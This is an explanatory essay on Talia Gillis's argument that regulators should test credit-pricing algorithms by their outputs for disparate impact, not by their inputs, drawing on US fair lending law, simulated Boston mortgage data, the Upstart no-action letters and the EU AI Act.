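# Talia Gillis on how regulators should test credit algorithms for disparate impact

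## Why does Gillis think that checking an algorithm's inputs fails?

Lenders in the United States charge borrowers different prices for similar loans, largely because some borrowers are more likely to default. A growing number of lenders use a machine-learning algorithm to estimate that risk. The algorithm learns from past loans which facts about a borrower predict default and how much weight to give each. US fair lending law, which prohibits discrimination in credit, limits the grounds on which prices may differ. Its rules date from a time when lenders considered a handful of facts and a loan officer set the final terms in person, and lawyers disagree about how to apply them to an algorithm that uses dozens or even thousands of facts.

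Most proposals try to control what goes into a credit algorithm. Talia Gillis, a law professor at Columbia, thinks this is a mistake. *The Input Fallacy* (Gillis 2022) argues that regulators should instead examine the prices the algorithm produces.

### What fair lending law forbids

The two most important statutes are the Fair Housing Act (FHA) of 1968 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974. The FHA covers housing, including mortgage terms, and forbids discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin. ECOA covers all types of credit. It first banned only discrimination based on sex and marital status, but Congress extended it in 1976 to race, color, religion and other grounds, and it now also covers age and income from public assistance. Any trait on these lists is a "protected characteristic".

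Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. The usual example from credit is redlining, the refusal of loans in mostly minority neighborhoods. Gillis reads the doctrine as forbidding such treatment even when it has a sound statistical basis, so a lender may not price loans by sex even if sex helps to predict default.

Disparate impact is discrimination by a rule that looks neutral but harms a protected group without sufficient justification. The doctrine came from employment law, where the Supreme Court in 1971 considered an employer's requirement that workers have a high school diploma and pass an aptitude test. A case has three steps, and the burden of proof shifts at each. The plaintiff has to show that a protected group fares worse and identify the policy that causes the gap. The lender then has to show a business justification for that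 policy. If the lender does, the plaintiff can still win by showing a less discriminatory way to reach the same goal. The Supreme Court upheld disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, in *Inclusive Communities*. It had made no such ruling on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act when Gillis wrote, though lower courts and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had accepted the claims under that law too. Federal agencies have since retreated from the doctrine.

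Lawyers also disagree about what disparate impact doctrine is for, and Gillis does not take a side. Some see an unexplained gap as evidence of intentional discrimination that nobody can prove directly. Others think the gap itself matters because it can entrench a group's disadvantage, whatever anyone intended.

Disparate treatment and disparate impact both came to focus on inputs, the facts about the borrower or the loan that are used to set the price. A disparate treatment claim depends on whether a protected characteristic was one of those inputs. A disparate impact claim starts with a gap in prices, but the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it fails unless the plaintiff can point to the policy that caused the gap. The two sides then argue about which inputs produced the gap and whether they bear on creditworthiness. A court can work through those questions when there are only five or six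 inputs.

### Two ways for an input to be biased

Nearly everything that lenders use to price credit reflects bias, and did so long before machine learning. Gillis distinguishes two kinds of biased input. A "biased world" input is an accurate fact that reflects past or present disadvantage. If employers underpay women, a woman's income really is lower, and a lender who prices on income carries that harm into credit. A "biased measurement" input misstates what the lender wants to know. Credit scores have traditionally counted mortgage payments but not rent, so a tenant who has never missed a payment looks like a worse risk than he is. Minority borrowers are more likely to have a record of paying rent, so the omission hurts them more.

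Gillis doubts that anyone could apply a rule based on this distinction, which would excuse lenders for the state of the world but hold them responsible for bad measurement. Income can suffer from both problems at once, if employers discriminate and the lender also defines income in a way that leaves out irregular work. It may also be impossible to tell from the data why an input correlates with race.

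Algorithms can make either bias better or worse. A more flexible method with more data draws finer distinctions between people, so it can turn small differences between groups into larger differences in price. But new data can also correct bad measurement, as when a lender starts to count rent. Nobody can tell from the list of inputs which effect will be larger. I think this is Gillis's central point, and it would hold even if some of the demonstrations below failed.

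### A simulated lender

Gillis tested input checks on an imaginary mortgage lender, using data from the Boston area. Mortgage lenders must report their applications under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston supplemented the 1990 reports with a survey of applicants' finances, jobs and properties. The combined dataset covers about 3,000 applications with some 40 variables each, and records race, age and marital status.

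The lender predicts default with a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts borrowers by a series of questions, such as whether their debt-to-income ratio is above some threshold, and gives a probability of default. The program then averages these probabilities. Gillis trained the forest on 2,000 borrowers and tested it on 2,000 others. The lender sets the price directly from the predicted risk, so any gap in predicted risk produces a gap in price.

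The Boston data show who got a loan but not who repaid it. To simulate repayment, Gillis fitted a model of the approval decisions, leaving out race, and rescaled it until the default rate among approved borrowers matched a published figure. This gave each applicant a probability of default, which the simulation used to draw defaults at random. Gillis and Spiess introduced the method in *Big Data and Discrimination* (2019), where they warned readers not to take the numbers as real-world observations and noted that the model assumes race has no direct effect on default. The simulation therefore shows how methods behave, not who actually defaults. It also uses the judgment of loan officers in 1990 as a proxy for repayment, so if those officers were prejudiced, some of their prejudice may be counted as default risk.

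Even without race as an input, the random forest predicted a higher median risk for minority applicants than for white ones. Its predictions also varied more across borrowers than those of a simple regression on four variables. Gillis changed both the method and the number of variables, so the comparison cannot separate their effects, but real lenders also tend to change the two together.

### Leaving out protected characteristics

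The simplest input check is to delete race, sex, age and other protected characteristics before training. Goldman Sachs relied on this check when a customer complained that his credit line was twenty times higher than his wife's, answering that its algorithms "do not know your gender".

Gillis replies that the remaining variables can reveal a deleted trait. Gillis removed age from the Boston data and predicted it from the other variables, then did the same with marital status. The predictions had an "area under the curve" (AUC) of 0.84 for age and 0.9 for marital status, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. For age, the task was only to predict whether an applicant was above or below the local median, which is easier than predicting a date of birth. But the variables were mostly ordinary mortgage data, and a lender with shopping or phone records could probably do better.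 The result does not depend on the invented defaults, because it uses only data from the applications.

An algorithm that can recover a trait from other data does not necessarily price by it, and Gillis grants that the risk varies. Suppose race helps to predict default only because it correlates with wealth, which the lender cannot see. Better data on wealth would then make race less useful, and an algorithm trained without race would gain little accuracy by reconstructing it. Age, however, may affect default directly, because an older borrower is less likely to live long enough to repay. If a lender deletes age and trains the algorithm on Amazon purchases, it may still price by age, and more data will make it better at doing so. Deleting a trait from the inputs therefore does not guarantee that the algorithm will ignore it.

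Excluding race as an input can also widen the gaps. For example, the number of children might predict default only among white applicants. Without race as an input, the algorithm has to apply one weight to everyone, and if most of the training data come from white applicants, the weight will fit them.

Gillis gives a similar example involving college attendance. Ability is spread equally across groups and makes default less likely, but the lender sees only who went to college, and colleges discriminate against minority applicants. A regression without race rates minority borrowers as riskier. Adding race narrows the gap, because a missing degree is weaker evidence of low ability in someone whom colleges were more likely to reject. This hypothetical example uses an ordinary regression and is separate from the mortgage data. It shows that removing race can widen the gap, but doesn't show how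 often this happens. Gillis expects that including a protected characteristic would instead widen the gap when the characteristic bears directly on default, and questions whether a lender could legally include race even to narrow a gap.

### Leaving out proxies

Some proposals also target other inputs that can stand in for race. Mikella Hurley and Julius Adebayo drafted a model bill that would stop credit scores from giving significant weight to data highly correlated with traits such as race, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed a related defense for lenders in 2019.

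The first problem is deciding which inputs are proxies. Under one definition, a proxy is an input that provides no information about default beyond what it reveals about the protected characteristic. To apply this definition, a regulator would need to know what causes default, and Gillis points out that nobody does. Even zip code, the textbook proxy for race, helps predict risk because house prices move differently in different places. Many inputs are partly a proxy and partly informative, and the two parts can't be separated.

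Regulators can measure how strongly an input correlates with a protected characteristic, but most of the inputs that lenders have always used correlate with race to some degree, and checking them one by one misses what they reveal in combination. When Gillis deleted race and the ten variables most correlated with it, the gap between the median risks of white and minority borrowers shrank but did not close. Some of the shrinkage came from having fewer variables, which makes all borrowers look more alike.

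Gillis then compared how well zip codes and mortgage variables predicted whether an applicant was Black. The mortgage variables did better at nearly every cutoff. The article lists an AUC of 0.86 for zip codes and 0.79 for the mortgage variables, which contradicts this finding, so the two figures look transposed. The result is not very surprising, since there were about forty mortgage variables, but it means that a regulator who bans zip codes and allows the other inputs has removed the weaker predictor of race.

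### Allowing only approved inputs

The strictest check allows only approved inputs, as Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz have suggested for insurance. Its usefulness depends on the standard for approval. If an input only has to predict default, a list adds little, since the algorithm can identify such inputs better than a person can.

If regulators allow only the inputs that lenders have traditionally used, people without credit files may remain unable to borrow. According to CFPB figures that Gillis cites, 26 million American adults, about 11%, had no credit record in 2010, and another 8.3% had records too thin or too old to score. Around 15% of Black and Latino consumers had no record, compared with 9% of white consumers. Data such as rent and utility payments could help lenders assess these people, but a list of traditional inputs would exclude it.

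Predictions also became less accurate and bunched around the average when Gillis cut the inputs down to a small set that included income, the debt-to-income ratio and features of the loan. Some risky borrowers benefit, because they pay less when the lender cannot tell them apart from safe ones. Gillis worries more that a lender who cannot tell them apart will refuse the whole group. The simulation does not include refusals, so it cannot show how common that would be. Andreas Fuster and colleagues, whom Gillis cites, predict that machine learning, with its greater accuracy, would bring somewhat more borrowers into the mortgage market and slightly narrow the racial gaps in acceptance, but would widen the gaps in interest rates, with Black and Hispanic borrowers paying more.

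The most developed rival to Gillis's view is the "input accountability test" of Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse, Nancy Wallace and Richard Stanton. As Gillis describes it, the test splits each input into a part that predicts the target, such as creditworthiness, and a remainder that does not. If the remainder correlates with a protected characteristic, the lender must drop the input. For example, part of a credit score that ignores rent payments still predicts default. If the remainder is lower for Black borrowers than for white borrowers of the same risk, the score fails the test because it penalizes Black borrowers for something unrelated to repayment.

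An earlier, more lenient version of the idea started from an economic model in which a household's repayment of debt depends on its existing debt, cost of borrowing, income, wealth and living expenses. Lenders could use an input that correlates with a protected characteristic only to the extent that it relates to that model. Gillis objects that nobody knows the true model. For instance, research on small loans in poor countries suggests that people may default less when they repay in public, because their reputation is at stake, and the model leaves this out. Lenders also seldom observe things like wealth directly, so someone has to judge by intuition which of many inputs reflect wealth.

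Gillis's main objection to the later, stricter version of the test is that almost no inputs would pass. Gillis doubts that even the traditional ones would, and if they failed, the test might rule out individual pricing altogether. Gillis did not run this test on the Boston data, so this is a prediction. A defender of the test could also answer that the law ought to catch a score with a racial penalty unrelated to default. Gillis's response to that kind of point is that it seems unreasonable to expect each lender to gather everything a credit bureau left out. That is a fair reply for rent records, but less so for measurements the lender controls, such as how it counts income from several jobs.

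Gillis also objects more generally to judging inputs one at a time. A court deciding whether an input is justified asks how it leads to default, but machine learning finds only correlations. An algorithm may find that people with Android phones default more often. Buying a different phone is unlikely to change anyone's risk, and phone type may be correlated with income or with something that nobody has identified. Courts have never demanded rigorous proof of causation, and have often accepted a believable explanation of why an input matters. Such explanations are easy to find for a few familiar inputs, but when thousands of inputs work in combination, the lender cannot honestly explain most of them and the plaintiff cannot say which one caused the gap.

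## How would a regulator test a pricing algorithm before it is used, and who would answer for the result?

Gillis proposes that regulators run the lender's algorithm on a set of hypothetical borrowers and look at the prices it produces. This outcome test has three stages.

First, the lender chooses its inputs and its algorithm, then trains the algorithm on past loans. This produces a pricing rule, which predicts a borrower's risk from the inputs and sets a price based on that risk. Nobody vets the inputs at this stage. Second, the regulator applies the rule to a dataset of borrowers whose race and other protected characteristics it knows, and compares the prices for, say, Black and white borrowers. Third, the regulator decides whether any gap between them amounts to discrimination.

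The criteria for that decision must not refer to the algorithm's inputs. Gillis doesn't supply an exact test, because lawyers still disagree about the purpose of disparate impact doctrine. In effect, the outcome test makes showing the gap, which is the first step in a disparate impact case, most of the case.

The borrowers are hypothetical only because they have not applied to this lender for a loan. Their records can come from real people, as they did for Gillis's simulated lender.

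### Why the test can come before the loans

Mortgage lenders used to set a "par rate" by formula and then let a broker or employee settle the final terms with the borrower, often with an incentive to charge more. In a series of cases around 2008, which Gillis and Spiess describe, plaintiffs argued that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid more than the par rate could explain. Nobody could establish whether brokers had charged more because of race or had given too much weight to something like the borrower's neighborhood, and the brokers might not have known themselves. So the plaintiffs challenged the lenders' policy of giving brokers discretion. They could do this only after borrowers had paid the higher prices, because until then there were no prices to examine.

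An automated pricing rule gives a price for any set of inputs, including those of people who have not applied, and anyone who runs it again on the same inputs gets the same price. Gillis therefore disagrees with the usual complaint that algorithms are "black boxes", and finds it hard to think of a more opaque process than human judgment. But if staff can still adjust the price or grant exceptions, a test of the algorithm does not cover their part of the decision.

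Gillis and Spiess called the idea "discrimination stress testing", after the stress tests that American regulators introduced for banks in February 2009. The Federal Reserve specifies a scenario, including figures for economic growth and house prices, and certain banks report how they would fare in it. The results help determine whether a bank needs more capital. Regulators would likewise use a discrimination stress test to look for problems before they occur, and would apply the same test to every lender.

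### Why reading the rule is not enough

A regulator may not be able to judge a pricing rule by reading which variables it uses. Using simulated mortgage data, Gillis and Spiess drew ten samples from the same population and ran a lasso on each, a kind of regression that drops variables that add little to its predictions. The variables it kept, out of more than eighty, varied a great deal from sample to sample. Yet in the three samples whose predictions they plotted, the spread of predicted risk within each racial group looked much the same.

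This happens because many inputs carry overlapping information, so which ones the algorithm keeps can depend on chance. A regulator who compared the lists of inputs would think these were very different lenders, although they would have charged each group similar prices. Gillis and Spiess judged the similarity by eye and used simulated defaults, but the experiment only has to show that rules with different inputs can produce similar prices.

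A more basic reason to run a pricing rule is that the racial gap it produces depends on the applicants it is applied to. A rule that charges more to people with high debts will produce a wide gap where debts differ by race and almost none where they don't. Gillis and Spiess showed this by applying the same random forest to two groups of applicants from the Boston area. The predicted risks of the racial groups were very similar in the more rural places but quite different in Suffolk County, which includes some of the most urban parts of the area.

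### Which borrowers to use

The choice of test population can decide the result. Gillis and Spiess suggest that a regulator could pick a population in which other characteristics correlate strongly with race, which would make the test more sensitive, or one made up of especially vulnerable borrowers. If the regulator wants to learn how a rule will affect the places where a lender does business, it should draw the sample from those places rather than from the whole country.

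To compare lenders, the regulator has to test all their pricing rules on the same population. If it compares the prices that two lenders actually charged, their racial gaps may differ only because their customers do. On a common population, any difference has to come from the pricing rules. But using a common population conflicts with the aim of matching the test to each lender's own market. The obvious solution is to test each rule twice, once on the common population and once on a local one.

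Using local samples also partly addresses the objection that real applicants may differ from the test population, but a lender still influences who applies. A lender that advertises only in white neighborhoods could easily pass the test. Gillis and Spiess concede in a footnote that the test is unsuitable for detecting redlining, which depends on whom the lender actually served. To detect redlining, regulators would still need records of real loans and applications.

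They also want the regulator to keep the exact dataset secret. Otherwise a lender could tune its rule until the gaps disappeared for the people in the dataset but remained for everyone else. The Federal Reserve similarly publishes the general terms of its stress tests but withholds many of the details and changes them periodically. A regulator of credit algorithms would probably have to change its dataset too, since a lender that submitted one version of its rule after another could gradually learn which changes improve its results.

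Getting the data would be harder, and Gillis does not explain how a regulator would do it. The regulator can run a rule only if its dataset contains every input the rule uses, and Gillis mentions a company in the auto loan business that uses 2,700. To test a lender that relies on shopping or phone records, the regulator would need such records for a large group of people whose race it also knows. To compare lenders on one population, it would need every lender's inputs for that population. The missing explanation may be the biggest practical gap in the proposal, and the problem is worst for the lenders with the most unusual data, whose prices are also the hardest to predict from a list of inputs.

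### Prices, approvals and missing defaults

Gillis focuses on prices but notes that a regulator could use the same method to test whom a lender would approve. Testing both would be wise because a pricing rule can produce a price for anyone, including people the lender would turn away. A lender might therefore show modest price gaps while refusing a large share of minority applicants.

One way to test approvals is to compare the model's mistakes across groups. Suppose a lender rejects everyone whose predicted risk of default is above 30%. Some of the people it rejects would have repaid, and some of the people it accepts will default. A regulator could check whether the lender wrongly rejects Black applicants more often than others. In Gillis's simulation, the predictions were more accurate for white borrowers than for others at nearly every cutoff. But Gillis cites research showing that a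 model often can't treat groups equally by every measure of such mistakes at once, so the regulator would have to choose among the measures.

Counting mistakes also requires knowing who would have repaid, and lenders learn this only about people who got a loan. Gillis acknowledges this problem, which statisticians call "selective labels", and cites a method others have developed to address it. The problem does not arise in the simulation because every applicant has a simulated outcome.

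The main version of the test compares prices, which requires no repayment data, so it avoids the problem at the second stage. The problem remains at the first stage, where the lender trains its model on people whom earlier lenders accepted. If those lenders turned away creditworthy minority applicants, the training data will contain few examples of such people repaying. The regulator also can't determine from prices alone whether a group is paying too much for the risk it poses.

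*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) audited loans from a large American online platform, using a test that goes back to the economist Gary Becker. If a lender holds one group to a harsher standard, its loans to that group should be more profitable than the rest. Loans to Black borrowers were less profitable than loans to other racial groups, and loans to men were less profitable than loans to women. By this measure, Black borrowers and men were paying less than their risk warranted. The lender could correct this by adding race and gender to its risk model, but according to the paper, that would violate fair lending law.

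A regulator who ran the same lender's rule on hypothetical borrowers could have measured the gap in prices but not discovered this. But an audit of returns has to wait until borrowers have repaid or defaulted, and it leaves out everyone the lender rejected. A regulator who cares about both prices and risk would need both methods.

### Who runs the test, and who is responsible

Gillis expects the regulator to run the test but mentions in a footnote that lenders could run it themselves and report the results. That would ease the data problem, since a lender already has the inputs its rule uses. But the proposal would lose much of its appeal, because each lender would know the test population and could tune its rule to it. Unless the regulator supplied the data, each lender would also test on a different population.

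A lender might not know its customers' race. Mortgage lenders have to collect and report it, but other lenders have no equivalent duty, which makes discrimination in car loans or credit cards hard to prove. Gillis and Spiess offer a good solution, which is to have the regulator test the algorithm on a dataset that includes race, so that the lender doesn't have to collect it. This works much less well when the lender runs the test on its own customers.

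The lender answers for what its model does, whoever runs the test. It may use any input the law doesn't forbid, but it can't excuse a gap in prices, as Goldman Sachs did, by pointing to what the model leaves out. The regulator would not have to identify the input that caused the gap, as a plaintiff must now. In return, the lender would not have to explain why a strange-looking input matters, provided that the resulting prices were acceptable. By the same logic, it should make no difference whether the lender built the model or bought it from a vendor, although Gillis does not state a rule on liability. Deliberately building a model to harm a group would still be illegal, whatever the test showed.

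The regulator also has to say which differences between borrowers justify different prices and how large a gap it will tolerate. Gillis and Spiess observe that courts and agencies have given little guidance on either point, partly because cases moved on so quickly to the policy behind the gap. The regulator also needs staff who can run a lender's model and interpret the results. Gillis thinks scholars dwell too much on the burden of these new responsibilities and overlook the new powers that come with them. Gillis seems right about the powers, but says little about what the work would cost.

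Gillis says the test would give lenders more legal certainty. At present, a lender that wants to move away from traditional pricing doesn't know how to comply with discrimination law. Under the proposal, it could find out before launch, when failing the test would mean revising the model instead of compensating borrowers. The secrecy of the dataset reduces this benefit, because the lender can't be sure of the result until it submits the model. The benefit also depends on how much legal protection a pass provides. Gillis and Spiess point out that the CFPB can already issue a "no-action letter", saying it does not intend to act against a company for a certain period. Such a letter would not stop a borrower from suing.

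### Changing models and the European rules

Lenders retrain their models as new data come in, so the rule that a regulator approved may soon be out of date. Gillis favors repeated testing and points to the periodic reports that the CFPB required from the online lender Upstart, but she does not say how large a change should trigger a new test, or what should happen to existing borrowers if a model fails one. The lasso experiment suggests that a regulator should rerun the test on a retrained model rather than compare its inputs with the old ones, since that comparison could raise a false alarm or miss a real change.

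Gillis also found a model for continuous testing in the European Union's proposed AI law of April 2021. The proposal classed AI systems that assess creditworthiness as "high-risk". Developers would have to test these systems before putting them on the market and monitor them afterwards. They would also have to look for bias and correct it, and could use protected characteristics to do so. Finally, they would have to certify that they had met the requirements, in an assessment reported to the regulator.

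The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and kept credit scoring in the high-risk category, but the duties for that category do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law passed that July, postponed them to December 2, 2027. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendment is in force. A private lender's system that is on the market before the new date will be exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly.

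From December 2027, the company that provides a credit-scoring system will have to take steps to detect, prevent and correct bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination. To prepare, it may already process sensitive data such as race for this purpose, where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. The lender must separately assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, according to a scholarly introduction to the Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. National bodies that enforce discrimination law will be able to obtain the documentation the Act requires when they need it for their work.

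The European system is closer to the option in Gillis's footnote than to her main proposal, because the companies do the testing. The amendment's list of the kinds of AI system for which outside assessors can be accredited includes biometric systems and various regulated products, but not credit scoring. The Act does not have regulators run every lender's model on a common, secret set of borrowers, and it sets no limit on how far prices may differ between groups. A European regulator could therefore receive full test reports from two lenders and still be unable to tell which one's pricing rule produces the larger gap between groups.

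## What should the algorithm's prices be compared with?

Almost any pricing rule produces some price gap between groups, because incomes, debts and credit records differ by race and sex before anyone applies for a loan. A regulator therefore needs something to compare the gap with. Gillis offers two comparisons rather than a single pass mark. The choice depends on what disparate impact law is for. If it exists to expose hidden discrimination, the regulator should check whether similar borrowers pay the same price. If it exists to stop lenders from deepening a group's disadvantage, the regulator should check whether the algorithm has widened the gap.

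### Similar borrowers

For the first comparison, the regulator lists the characteristics it accepts as legitimate grounds for charging different prices, which Gillis calls the "similarly situated" set. It then checks whether prices differ between groups among borrowers who match on all of these characteristics. It could do this by regressing price on race, with the characteristics as control variables. Only the gap that remains after controlling for them counts against the lender.

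The result depends heavily on how many characteristics the regulator lists. Longer lists tend to explain more of the gap, and a list of every predictive input explains all of it. An algorithm gives the same price to any two borrowers with the same inputs, so no racial gap remains once the regulator matches borrowers on all of them. Any algorithm that left out race would pass, and the regulator would be back to checking whether race was an input.

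Data on who defaults therefore can't determine what belongs in the set. Age and marital status may help predict default, but the law restricts their use. The regulator has to make a moral and legal choice about which differences borrowers should have to pay for. Credit scores are a hard case because they predict default but may themselves be a source of disadvantage. A regulator who puts them in the set excuses whatever price gap they cause.

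In older cases, regulators could often avoid choosing a comparison. The working paper *Differential Validity in Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2025) describes the government's 2013 case against the car lender Ally. Ally calculated a "buy rate" from each borrower's risk and let dealers add a markup. Black borrowers paid markups 0.29 percentage points higher, on average, than white borrowers with similar buy rates. In effect, regulators could use the lender's own formula to identify similarly situated borrowers. A fully automated lender has no markup to examine, and its formula is itself under suspicion.

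A lender can use inputs outside the similarly situated set, so the set differs from the lists of approved inputs that Gillis rejects. For example, a regulator might leave rent payments out of the set, but a lender could still use them to reach people with thin credit files, as long as they did not create a large price gap between similar borrowers. The regulator can also test the same prices with several versions of the set, which shows openly how much each choice affects the result.

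### A baseline that moves

The second comparison is with a baseline, such as traditional credit pricing. Gillis uses a baseline because traditional pricing also relies on biased inputs. A regulator who demanded no price gap between groups would hold algorithms to a much harsher standard than the traditional pricing they replace, and might block a model that makes credit cheaper for everyone.

Traditional pricing is a sensible baseline when a lender first wants to use a new technology. It becomes too easy to beat once most lenders have stopped using it, so Gillis suggests raising the standard over time. She gives no schedule for raising it and no formula for the new baseline.

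An invented example shows how the two comparisons can disagree. Suppose traditional pricing charges group A 6.0% and group B 6.8%, and a new algorithm charges them 5.8% and 6.5%. The gap has fallen from 0.8 to 0.7 percentage points, so the algorithm passes the second test. When the regulator controls for income and debt, 0.3 points remain unexplained, so the algorithm fails the first test unless the regulator tolerates a gap of that size. If the regulator also controls for credit scores, the unexplained gap drops to 0.05 points and the algorithm probably passes. The algorithm's prices are the same in both cases, so the result of the first test depends on whether the regulator thinks it fair to charge group B more for having lower credit scores.

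A change in the baseline can also change the verdict. If the typical gap among lenders later falls to 0.5 points, an algorithm with a gap of 0.7 goes from better than the market to worse. A narrower gap also may not make anyone better off. If the algorithm had charged 6.3% and 6.8%, it would have cut the gap to 0.5 points just by charging group A more. A regulator should look at the prices as well as the gap.

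### The Upstart letters

The CFPB tried something close to the second comparison with Upstart, an online lending platform that uses machine learning and unconventional data. In September 2017, CFPB staff gave Upstart the bureau's first no-action letter, which covered ECOA. The staff did not endorse any particular variable or technique. In return, Upstart agreed to share information about its applicants and its decisions.

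In August 2019 the CFPB reported the results of Upstart's comparison, on its own data, of its model with a hypothetical one that used only traditional application and credit-file data, without machine learning. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, and the average annual percentage rate on approved loans was 16% lower, according to Wiley Connect's *CFPB Highlights Innovative Uses of Data and Machine Learning in Credit*. Reg Report's *Bureau asserts use of ‘alternative data’ by one firm reaped benefits* (2019) adds that the model approved applicants with credit scores from 620 to 660 about twice as often, and was 32% more likely to approve applicants under 25 and 13% more likely to approve those with incomes below $50,000. The CFPB saw no disparities for minority applicants, women or people aged 62 or over that called for further analysis under the company's compliance plan.

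Gillis thinks this kind of comparison should be the core of fair lending analysis. But the Upstart version was a fairly weak test, because the company ran it and the baseline was a hypothetical model. A poor traditional model would make almost any replacement look good. Higher approval rates also don't show that the gap between two groups has narrowed. If approval rates of 40% and 20% both rise by 27%, the gap grows from 20 percentage points to about 25.

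The CFPB, which has since dropped disparate impact from its ECOA rules, issued a second letter in November 2020 with more detailed conditions. Upstart had to test its model periodically for adverse impact and for predictive accuracy in each group, and report the results. It also had to compare how well its model and other credit models expanded access to credit.

Upstart also had an independent monitor, the law firm Relman Colfax. In its first report, in 2021, the firm argued against controlling for other factors when first measuring a gap, as Caro and colleagues note. Its worry was that controls can hide the effect of the policy being examined. On this view the similarly situated set would start out empty, and the regulator in the invented example would begin with the full gap of 0.7 points. It would then be up to the lender to justify the gap at the next step of the case.

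### The best model the lender could have used

The third step of a disparate impact case suggests a more demanding baseline, the less discriminatory alternative. Here the lender's model is compared with other models that would have served the lender about as well. Courts have rarely reached this step. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that it deserves much more attention, because many different models can usually perform a task about equally well. The paper argues that in nearly all cases some of these models will have smaller disparities than the one the lender chose, and that lenders should therefore have a duty to look for them.

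They probably do have to look, since chance alone did not produce a noticeably fairer model in Gillis and Spiess's lasso experiment.

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, built a method for finding less discriminatory alternatives to a lender's model for approving loans, not for pricing them. If a lender loses *L* on a default and earns *R* on a repaid loan, a loan is worth making when the chance of repayment is at least *L*/(*L* + *R*). A common rule of thumb is that the earnings from three repaid loans cover the loss on one default, which puts the cutoff at 75%. The lender's profit depends on how often it turns away people who would have repaid and how often it lends to people who default. An acceptable alternative must do no worse than the lender's model on either kind of mistake. Among acceptable models,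 the method looks for the one with the smallest gap between groups, measured in this study as the difference in the share of good borrowers turned away.

Most methods for training fair models replace these counts of mistakes with smooth approximations that are easier to optimize. If such a method finds no better model, one may still exist that the approximation missed. Gillis and colleagues count the mistakes exactly and search only linear models, which add up weighted inputs and approve anyone whose total is high enough. The program returns the best model it has found and a lower limit on the gap for any linear model. If that model's gap equals the limit, this proves that no linear model has a smaller gap on that data.

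They ran 18 audits, using three public datasets, two types of lender's model and three scenarios. The scenarios were a standard one, one in which the lender tightened its standards, and one in which fewer borrowers repaid. The program found a model with a smaller gap in every audit, and in 14 it proved that the model was the best possible. In the standard scenario with data from the credit-scoring company FICO, a logistic regression had a gap of 13.9 percentage points between people with thin credit files and everyone else. The alternative cut this to 3.3 points. Having a thin file is not a protected characteristic, but lenders use it as a proxy for one in internal audits. The audits on the other two datasets compared men and women.

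The study also tested the alternative models on people whose data had not been used in the search. The gap was still smaller in 15 of the 18 audits, and in the FICO example it fell from 10.2 to 2.3 points. But the limits on mistakes often did not hold on the new data. In 15 audits, the alternative had a higher rate of wrongful approvals than the lender's model. In the FICO example, both kinds of mistake rose by about one point, which many people would accept for such a large reduction in the gap. In one audit on German credit data, the share of defaulters who got a loan rose from 34% to 62%. That dataset has only 1,000 people, and the alternative had turned away no good borrowers during the search, so it had probably fitted a small sample too closely. The study provides good evidence that lenders can often find models with smaller gaps, but weaker evidence that they can do so without making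 more mistakes.

The main question about less discriminatory alternatives is therefore how much accuracy a lender must give up. Under the official commentary on the ECOA rules, the test was whether another method could "reasonably" meet the lender's need as well. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, argue that no purely numerical definition will work and that the law has to rely on a reasonableness standard of this kind. Lenders have meanwhile set their own rules. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), an interview study of practitioners, found that some companies build thousands of candidate models and pick the fairest one whose performance is within 1–2% of the best. Others search much less thoroughly, and participants complained that regulators had never said how to run the tests.

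Gillis and colleagues warn that a lender could pick a measure of disparity by which no better model exists and then present the result as proof of fairness. Even an honest search for a better model covers only the data and the type of model the lender tried. A lender that already uses the least discriminatory model available passes this test, however wide the remaining disparity is.

### Models that work better for some groups

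Comparing approval rates can miss a problem, because two groups can have the same rate even when the model is much better at predicting who will repay in one of them. In the published version of their article, Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2026) argue that regulators should measure this difference in accuracy, which they call "differential validity". In the working paper, they imagine a lender that uses an excellent risk score for one group and flips a coin for the other. Say each group has 100 applicants, half of whom would repay. In the first group, the lender approves exactly the 50 who would repay. In the second, it also approves about 50, but only around 25 of them would repay. The other 25 or so will default, and about 25 applicants who would have repaid are turned down.

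To detect the difference, Caro and colleagues compare approval rates only among applicants who would repay, which are 100% and 50% in the example. They cite research by Nelson and Laura Blattner that real credit scores contain more random error for minority borrowers, mainly because their credit histories are shorter or thinner. Lenders may have little reason to fix this, because a small group can be expensive to model well and a lender that turns away a good borrower bears only part of the harm. The legal argument for this comparison is also strong, since Congress wrote that ECOA's purpose was to make credit "equally available to all credit-worthy customers".

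But better accuracy can widen the gap in approvals. If only 30 people in the second group would repay, a lender flipping the coin would still approve about 50, the same as in the first group. With a perfect score, it would approve 30. Switching to that score would make the lender fairer to good borrowers in the second group but make it look worse on the usual measure. Caro and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and leave it to future work, along with the problem of determining which rejected applicants would have repaid. They make an argument about what to measure and report no results from real loans.

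### Borrowers of equal risk

Another view is that borrowers are similarly situated if they pose the same risk. In a paper that Gillis cites, Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and two colleagues proposed a "risk-adjusted regression", which estimates each person's risk and controls for that alone. They wanted to avoid two mistakes in choosing controls. A regulator that leaves out something that affects risk may find discrimination where there is none, and one that controls for something that differs by race but has little to do with risk may miss real discrimination.

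Goel also co-wrote *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, as did Robert Bartlett, who helped devise the input accountability test. The paper defines pricing discrimination as a price gap that differences in creditworthiness can't explain, and cites court decisions that accept no other justification. It also argues, as Gillis does, that controlling for every input is useless.

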